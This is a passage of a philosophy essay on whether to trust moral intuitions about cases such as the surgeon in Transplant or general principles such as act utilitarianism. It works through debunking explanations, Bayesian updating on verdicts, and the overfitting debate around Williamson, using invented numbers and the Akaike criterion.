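Disgust is the most obvious possible cause of the Transplant verdict, and it has a poor record as a guide to right and wrong. But the version in which the surgeon takes the organs by pressing a button leaves out most of what is disgusting. If people who read only that version also condemn the operation, disgust at cutting the young man open is not the whole cause.

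Loss aversion of the usual size can't explain why nearly everyone condemns the operation. It does fit the case, since the healthy young man's death would count as a loss and the survival of the five, who are already dying, as a gain. But in experiments with money, people typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. If they weighed lives the same way, killing one person would count roughly as much as failing to save two, and they would approve of an operation that saved five.

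A utilitarian has a better explanation of the verdict. People have a useful habit of condemning doctors who kill their patients, and they may keep it even when the story rules out the usual harm. Habits can mislead in this way, as when an honest person feels guilty the first time she bluffs at poker, though all the players have agreed to bluffing. So the explanation does fairly well on the first condition.

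It does worse on the second. People learn to save the greater number in ordinary emergencies, where the rescuer doesn't have to kill anybody. A critic can say that the utilitarian has extended this habit to a situation it doesn't suit. Singer's rational intuition doesn't help him here either, because someone can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still think that the surgeon may not kill to prevent them. Singer needs the stronger claim that one should always bring about the smaller loss, which the critic denies.

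Whether habit has better support than the verdict is partly an empirical question. Researchers could vary the secrecy of the operation and the young man's consent separately. If people condemned the surgeon much less when the young man volunteered, but secrecy made little difference, they would be responding to consent more than to the usual harm. The utilitarian could reply that consent has no importance of its own, but the two sides disagree partly about that. Until somebody finds a cause that both sides consider irrelevant, a critic has reason to discount her verdict a little for the possibility of habit, but not to set it aside.

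### Debunking within reflective equilibrium

Singer draws a wider conclusion from the research. In *Fresh Air?*, Folke Tersman describes Singer's target as the practice of criticising a moral theory because it conflicts with common intuitions. Singer sees little point in fitting principles to judgements that are only evolved reactions, so he also rejects reflective equilibrium, at least as Rawls presented it.

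Tersman had answered in 2008 that even if the research did show some intuitions to be unreliable, wide reflective equilibrium could take this into account by adding the findings to a person's background theories. Norbert Paulo defends the method in a similar way. Berker objects that Tersman is too quick to concede that the research might show such intuitions to be unreliable. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* takes an intermediate position, using the neuroscience to argue for a modest role for intuitions but denying, against Singer, that we have to abandon reflective equilibrium altogether.

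Tersman's answer seems right, and Singer's own argument illustrates it. To discount the verdict against pushing the man, Singer has to judge that closeness is morally irrelevant, and that judgement has to be weighed against the verdict, as anyone seeking a wide equilibrium would ordinarily do. Singer's complaint that such a wide method is close to vacuous has little force here, because a particular finding usually affects only some verdicts. For example, evidence that people overreact to physical contact would be no reason to discount the verdict that one may not break a promise to a dying friend for a slightly better result.

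But the method can use such a finding only if someone looks for it. A reader who never asks what caused her verdict on the surgeon could bring it into equilibrium with all her other beliefs even if disgust caused it.

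## Deciding what to give up when a principle and a verdict still conflict

A reader who looks for a cause that discredits her verdict may not find one. She has reworded Transplant, judged it before and after other cases, and asked what might have caused her verdict, and she still thinks it would be wrong for the surgeon to operate. Act utilitarianism, which implies that operating is permissible, also still seems right to her. Her verdict and the theory can't both be true, so she has to decide which to give up, or how far to lower her confidence in each.

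### Whether to trust cases or principles

Bealer would have her defer to the case. He thinks that theoretical intuitions are usually far more fallible than intuitions about concrete cases. Physicists who dispute a measurement likewise go back to something both sides can read without relying on the disputed theory, such as where a pointer rests on a dial. He also notes that Parmenides, Spinoza, Hume and many others built systems on a few general claims they found compelling, while their opponents found the opposite claims just as compelling. He thinks it is hubris to suppose that our own general intuitions have become reliable. Verdicts on cases, however, have ended some disputes. Logical behaviourists held that being in pain is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Their critics described people trained like Spartans never to show pain, and few philosophers now doubt that such people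 could be in pain.

Bealer's examples of success come from the philosophy of mind, science and knowledge. In ethics, utilitarians have known about cases like Transplant for decades without giving up their theory. Philosophers also disagree about where cases carry most weight. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, wrote that people who study knowledge or causation almost universally assume that intuition beats theory, whereas ethics is quite different. Herok compares this with James Griffin's remark that a repugnant conclusion ends an argument in ethics but not in other branches of philosophy. So the reader can't decide whether to give up the principle or the verdict by following common practice.

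Sidgwick, Singer and Huemer lean towards principles. Sidgwick wanted to rest ethics on a few abstract axioms, and Singer thinks that our reactions to particular cases owe too much to evolution and custom. Huemer argued in 2008 that emotion, upbringing and evolved habit can easily influence our judgments about vivid cases and familiar rules of conduct, but have much less influence on our judgments about formal claims, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He also warned that people who make broad claims about what is right may be generalising from too few examples, so he put most trust in formal claims. Act utilitarianism is a broad claim about which acts are right, and people may well reach it by generalising from ordinary cases in which helping more people is plainly better. Huemer's argument therefore gives the reader little reason to prefer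 it to her verdict.

Formal claims can still help overturn a verdict. *Intuitions about Cases and Principles* (Galan Tames 2018) cites Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness, then for any ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Huemer accepts this conclusion, partly because it follows from premises that include the claim about A, B and C, and he attributes the contrary intuition to several distorting influences.

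Kant provides one example where the verdict should be given up and another where, most people would say, the principle should be. Powers notes in *Moral Overfitting* that Kant's principle of treating every person as an end implies that unequal marriage is wrong, although Kant, like the people around him, believed that husbands were superior to their wives. In that case the principle was right and the verdict was wrong. But Kant's rule against lying led him to conclude that one may not lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is, and most people would say he should have trusted the verdict that lying is permissible there over the rule.

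Galan Tames argues that neither verdicts about cases nor principles should start with more weight than the other. People should give some credence to whatever seems plausible, cases and principles can seem equally plausible, and at the outset of inquiry nobody has reason to think that intuitions about cases are systematically unreliable. He also points out that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of claim. One can ask about saving one person, then two, twenty or a hundred, or narrow a claim about all human beings to those in Latin America, without finding a point at which a case becomes a principle. Anyone who always preferred one kind to the other would need such a point.

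Even if a principle and a conflicting verdict seem equally plausible at first, the reader can't stay confident of both, because a claim can't be more probable than anything it implies. Act utilitarianism implies that the surgeon may operate, so a reader who is 90 per cent sure that the surgeon may not can be at most 10 per cent sure of the theory. Every other case the theory covers also limits how confident she can be in it, which is a good reason for caution about sweeping principles. Equally, if she starts out 70 per cent sure of the theory, she can be at most 30 per cent sure that the operation is wrong. To decide which confidence to lower, she has to ask how much evidence her reaction to the case provides.

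### What one verdict does to a theory

Suppose, with invented numbers, that before she reads Transplant she gives act utilitarianism a probability of 0.7. She thinks that she would condemn the operation with probability 0.9 if the theory were false and 0.2 if it were true. She then reads the case and condemns the operation:

probability after = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34

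One verdict has made the theory more likely false than true but has not refuted it. Since there is still a 34 per cent chance that a theory permitting the operation is correct, she can be at most 66 per cent sure that the operation is wrong, though she may feel much surer.

The starting figures are easy to get wrong. The 0.7 should exclude the evidence from Transplant. Most philosophers have known the case since they were students, so their present confidence in utilitarianism already reflects it, and applying the formula to that figure would count the case twice. The 0.9 is an average over all the other theories, some of which also permit the operation, such as a consequentialism that values knowledge as well as well-being. Suppose such theories make up half of the remaining 0.3, and that she would condemn the operation with probability 0.2 if one of them were true. If the figure for the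 rest stays at 0.9, the average is 0.55, and her verdict lowers the probability of act utilitarianism from 0.7 to only about 0.46.

The 0.2 is the most important figure and the hardest to defend. It expresses how likely she is to condemn the operation even though it is permissible. If some bias would lead her to condemn it with probability 0.8 in that situation, the result is very different:

probability after = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.56 / 0.83 ≈ 0.67

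She hardly has to change her mind, because she would probably have condemned the operation either way.

Critics of utilitarianism rarely rely on one case. They add the man on the footbridge, the innocent person whom a judge frames to stop a riot, the passenger thrown off a sinking lifeboat, and the hostage whom somebody shoots to save the other hostages. If her reactions to these five cases were independent and each had the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the theory's probability would fall from 0.7 to about 1 in 800. But all five cases involve killing one person to save several. If one bias produces all five reactions, anyone who has the first would have the others too, so the other four give her almost no further evidence and the theory's probability stays at about 0.67.

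This suggests looking for verdicts that are unlikely to share a cause. After one runaway trolley case, a secretly broken promise to a dying friend is a better second case against utilitarianism than another trolley. Powers counts 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm, many with further variations. Someone who has judged all 25 may have only a few independent pieces of evidence.

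### Complicating a theory to save a verdict

The reader may try to avoid the choice by amending her theory until it agrees with her verdict. She could say that people should maximize well-being unless doing so means using someone without his consent. To allow taking the drop of blood that would save a million people, she could add that consent matters only if the harm to him is large enough or the number saved small enough. But if some of her verdicts are wrong, she will eventually amend a good theory to match one of them, even though each amendment looks like an improvement.

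This is overfitting, a problem scientists know well. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, explains it with curves. For any number of measurements, one can find an equation with the same number of adjustable terms whose curve passes through every point. If some measurements are wrong, the curve passes through those too, and it usually misses the next measurement badly. Adding another term fixes that miss, but the new curve usually misses the measurement after that. A scientist who insists on a simple curve accepts a looser fit, but can spot a bad measurement more easily because it lies far from the curve.

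Williamson thinks that philosophers who analysed knowledge after Gettier followed the first course. They added a condition to exclude one counterexample, then an alternative to allow for another, and he compares the results with the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits. He blames a method in which one accepted verdict is enough to overturn a theory. He calls this method error-fragile, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg's term for a method in which a single mistake can do great damage. He thinks that being more careful about verdicts helps only a little, since philosophers have already studied the standard cases closely for decades.

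Weatherson drew a bolder conclusion about Gettier, suggesting that philosophers might have done better to keep the theory that knowledge is justified true belief and explain away the intuition that Smith does not know. He argued that the sign of a faulty intuition is that respecting it would mean giving up a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated and idiosyncratic one. He did not think simplicity was enough to save a theory, since the theory that a person knows whatever is true, provided that she exists, is very simple but hopeless. But he thought a theory could survive a few counterexamples, especially if they were strange or people's intuitions about them were weak.

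Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, supports a weaker claim, that knowledge may still turn out to be justified true belief. He argues that noisier data favor simpler theories ("more noise means simpler curves"), and he thinks that verdicts about Gettier cases are especially noisy. In one experiment, people read that a detective thought a suspect was guilty, a belief that was justified but true only by luck. Nearly half later misremembered the sentence as saying that the detective "knew" it. In another, people were fairly willing to say that someone knew a pen was there after somebody had swapped it for a nearly identical one, but not when the fact that made the belief true changed from Jones's owning a Ford to Brown's being in Barcelona. Weinberg grants that most people deny knowledge in most of these cases. He concludes only that philosophers don't yet know how to weigh this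 pattern of verdicts against the simplicity of the justified-true-belief theory.

Although Williamson is the best-known critic of overfitting, he rejects the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. He says its defender must identify the mental shortcut that misleads people about Gettier cases, show independently that people use it, show how it leads to the verdict, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief when people's use of the word fits something else better. He knows of no promising attempt at any of these. He also thinks the theory shows signs of overfitting, because its conditions have little to do with one another. People say that a dog or a small child knows where its food is without asking whether its belief is justified. Weatherson and Williamson both value simplicity but reach opposite conclusions about the same three-part theory, so it can be as hard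 to tell which theory is simple as to tell which verdict is true.

A utilitarian who rejects the verdict on the surgeon has the same four tasks. She can name a shortcut, the habit of condemning doctors who kill, and explain how it leads to the verdict, but she still needs better evidence that it does. The fourth task may be easier for her than for Weatherson. A comment on *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (Leiter 2025), a blog post about Williamson's book, objects that a mistake in using language is a lapse from competent use, so it makes little sense to call a robust pattern of use a mistake. This objection seems serious where everyone's use of a word helps to fix its meaning. It has less force for "wrong", since whole societies once agreed that slavery was permissible, and we don't conclude that "permissible" meant something that made them right.

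### Counting misses and adjustable parts

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Weinberg quotes, compared moral intuitions to data points and moral principles to curves fitted to them. The larger the errors he expects in the intuitions, the simpler the curve he prefers. Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation (2013) develops this model. Beckstead argues that moral intuitions are less reliable than people hope, so we should judge a moral view by how it does across whole classes of cases, and not drop it over a few counterexamples. To apply this advice, one needs to know how many more verdicts a theory may get wrong in exchange for being simpler.

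Statisticians have several ways to set such a price. One is the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a theory fitted to old data will predict new data from the same source:

score = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(probability of the data according to the theory)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, a parameter is an adjustable part of the theory, and a lower score is better. The first term is needed because a parameter improves the fit to old data even when it only matches their errors.

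Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reader has 20 verdicts, each with the same independent chance of being wrong. A theory with 2 parameters misses three of them, and a theory with 8 parameters misses none. If the chance of error is 15 per cent, the simple theory gives the data a probability of 0.15³ × 0.85¹⁷, for a score of 4 + 16.9 = 20.9. The complex theory gives them 0.85²⁰, for a score of 16 + 6.5 = 22.5. If the chance is 5 per cent, the complex theory has the lower score.

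| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Simple theory (2 parameters, 3 misses) | Complex theory (8 parameters, no misses) | Better theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | 20.9 | 22.5 | Simple |
| 5 per cent | 23.7 | 18.1 | Complex |

The six extra parameters give the complex theory a penalty of 12 points whatever the error rate. Each miss adds 2 × ln((1 − e) / e) points to the simple theory's penalty, where e is the error rate. That is about 3.5 points at 15 per cent and 5.9 at 5 per cent, so three misses add 10.4 or 17.7. The two theories tie at an error rate of about 12 per cent, and the simple theory does better above it. The preference for the simple theory therefore depends on how often the verdicts are wrong, not on a general rule that simple theories are more likely to be true.

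The reliability of the verdicts that the simple theory misses also matters. If each of the three has only a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the misses count about 23 points against the simple theory, and the complex theory wins easily. If only the verdict on the surgeon is that reliable, and the other two are hesitant and each have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the misses count about 11 points against the simple theory, and it narrowly wins. Three counterexamples therefore make a much stronger argument if the verdicts on all three are clear.

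Twenty verdicts are also very few for eight parameters. A common correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1) to the score, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of data points. This adds 0.7 for the simple theory and 13.1 for the complex one, so the simple theory wins at 5 per cent too, with 24.4 against 31.1. Statisticians worked out this correction for a different kind of data, so the figures are only rough here. Still, they suggest that the plain criterion's penalty is too small for a theory with nearly one parameter for every two verdicts.

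Counting the parameters of a moral theory is harder than this. Williamson warns that in most of philosophy the choice of what to count would be arbitrary. Even in mathematics the count can mislead, since a single number can encode several others. *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Argumenta's call for papers for a special issue on Williamson's book, lists how to make sense of overfitting in philosophy among the open questions.

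Williamson accuses Kit Fine's theory of meaning of having too many adjustable parameters. Fine answers that one of them is a constant, like the speed of light, because the nature of things fixes it. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a reply to comments that Fine published in 2026, Williamson says that a constant with an unknown value still gives a theory's supporters room to adjust the theory. The number of lives at which consent stops mattering, if there is one, is presumably also fixed, but nobody knows what it is, so a theorist can set it at a hundred to fit one verdict and move it to a thousand to fit the next. The exception for the drop of blood therefore adds at least one parameter, and another if it also limits the harm to the person used.

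### Where the error rate comes from

The choice between the two theories depends on the error rate of her verdicts, which can't be estimated from the theories themselves. Three of her 20 verdicts (15 per cent) are wrong if the simple theory is true, and none is wrong if the complex theory is true. When she scores each theory at the error rate that fits it best, the complex theory does better, with 16.0 against 20.9 (lower is better). But this comparison proves little, because a theory adjusted to match every verdict implies an error rate of zero even if some of the verdicts are wrong.

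Independent survey estimates of how often framing changes a moral judgement imply that it makes at least about one answer in ten false, just under the 12 per cent at which the theories do equally well. The true rate is probably higher, since framing is only one source of error. But that figure concerns individual people's answers, and philosophers usually build theories on verdicts that most people share. If half of the respondents lean the wrong way because of the order of two stories, the group will look divided, and a careful philosopher will not use the verdict. Random slips also cancel out across a group. An error that nearly everyone makes remains in the shared verdict and causes little disagreement, so surveys that measure disagreement are least useful for detecting the errors that matter most in fitting a theory.

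McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, uses a related point against the whole analogy with science. Scientists have good reason to prefer simple models because complex ones fit random noise. McIntyre argues that philosophers' intuitions are not noisy in this sense. When they are unreliable, they are usually systematically biased, and preferring simpler theories does not reduce bias. If a bathroom scale adds two kilograms to every reading, the simplest curve through the readings will also be two kilograms too high.

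This is a strong objection to borrowing the Akaike criterion, which estimates how well a theory will predict further data from the same source. If everyone has a bias about killing, a theory that builds in the bias will predict further verdicts about killing very well, but it will be wrong about killing itself. The objection seems especially awkward for Williamson, who thinks the errors in philosophers' data come largely from shortcuts that all humans share.

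Williamson has a partial answer, because the shortcuts he describes go wrong only in a minority of cases. Suppose a bias affects only verdicts on killing by hand, and a simple theory fits everything else. The affected verdicts will then stand out as a cluster the theory doesn't fit, whereas a complex theory would have fitted them too. A simple theory can therefore show where to look for a bias, though someone still has to find it. If the bias affects all the verdicts, nothing will stand out, and the bias may also lie behind the verdicts that the simple theory fits. One of Williamson's shortcuts treats each reason as adding its own weight regardless of the others, and he thinks that this sometimes gives incorrect results. Someone who finds it obvious that five lives must outweigh one may be relying on it.

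Powers suggests screening the cases instead of the theories. Scientists often guard against overfitting by testing the finished model on data they set aside, but Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good data to do this, or know which to set aside. Ethicists also can't check a theory about trolleys the way a forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky. Powers therefore recommends giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate, such as "someone can harm one person to save many". The bystander and the footbridge fit this rule. Kamm's Tractor Case, in which a tractor also threatens the five and the body of the person on the other track would stop it, needs an additional rule, so Powers would be slower to amend a theory because of it.

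The basic story of Transplant passes this test, since the surgeon can harm one person to save five. But the version that counts against act utilitarianism adds perfect secrecy, certain recovery and a surgeon with good reason to believe in both. A utilitarian could compare these additions to the tractor, but a critic can reply that they add no new moral feature and only remove distracting side effects. This reply seems right, because a theory meant to cover every possible act has to cover this one. Powers grants that anyone looking for an exceptionless moral law, and not just a useful model, must take even the Tractor Case into account.

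The reader can do a modest test of her principle on new cases. After settling on a principle that fits the surgeon, the trolley and the footbridge, she can write down what it implies about cases she has not yet judged, and ask people who don't know the principle to judge them. If she then needs a new exception for every second case, the principle probably fit the first cases largely because she could adjust it. This tests how well the principle predicts verdicts, so by McIntyre's argument it will not reveal a bias that everybody shares.

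### Who may accept a counterintuitive result

In *Biting Bullets*, Greco distinguishes bullet biters, who want a simple general theory and follow it wherever it leads, from particularists, who start with their judgements about cases and distrust any theory that strays far from them. Particularists can keep every verdict but have no principles to explain any of them, while bullet biters can explain many verdicts because their theory is rigid enough to conflict with some. Greco reads Williamson as arguing that people who want explanations must sometimes accept odd conclusions.

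That is a good reason to want a theory that could conflict with one's judgements, but it does not favour utilitarianism in particular. The consent principle is also rigid. Without an added exception, it forbids taking the drop of blood that would save a million people, and anyone who accepts that implication bites a bullet too. Utilitarians also rely on cases. Greco notes that some people accept utilitarian principles because they think nothing else does justice to cases like Singer's, in which a passer-by should rescue a child drowning in a pond even though he will muddy his clothes. Galan Tames reports that Singer has said the story only illustrates his principle. But a reader who accepts the principle because of the story can't dismiss Transplant just because it is a case.

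Whether a person may reasonably accept that the surgeon should operate depends on how much support her theory had before she considered the case. In the first calculation above, her confidence in the theory fell from 0.7 to 0.34, so she should not go on believing it. If she had begun at 0.95, the same verdict would have left her at 0.81, and she could have kept the theory and called the verdict a probable mistake. But she would need good reasons for starting at 0.95, and her enthusiasm for the theory would not count. Its simplicity might be a good reason, and its success with verdicts unlike the one in dispute would be a better one. Someone with less support for the same theory could be unreasonable in accepting the same conclusion.

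Someone who gives up a theory need not adopt a rival. Another comment on Leiter's post gives the example of a geometer who knows only Euclid's geometry but doubts its postulate that exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point outside it. She could keep Euclid's geometry because it is the best available, but the comment suggests that she should suspend judgement until she has worked out an alternative. Probabilities support this advice, because a theory can be more probable than each of its rivals and still be probably false. If act utilitarianism has a probability of 0.34 and four rivals share the rest equally, each rival has about 0.17, but the probability that utilitarianism is false is 0.66.

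The reader can suspend judgement about the theories and still reach a judgement about the surgeon. If all four rivals forbid the operation, she can be about 66 per cent sure that it is wrong without knowing which of them explains why. She can also accept utilitarianism as a working hypothesis, to find out how much it explains, without believing it. A surgeon deciding whether to operate can't treat it that way. If she is 67 per cent sure that she should operate, there is still a one in three chance that she would be wrongfully killing a man who refused. She would have to compare that wrong with the wrong of letting five people die, and act utilitarianism and its rivals disagree about how the two compare.
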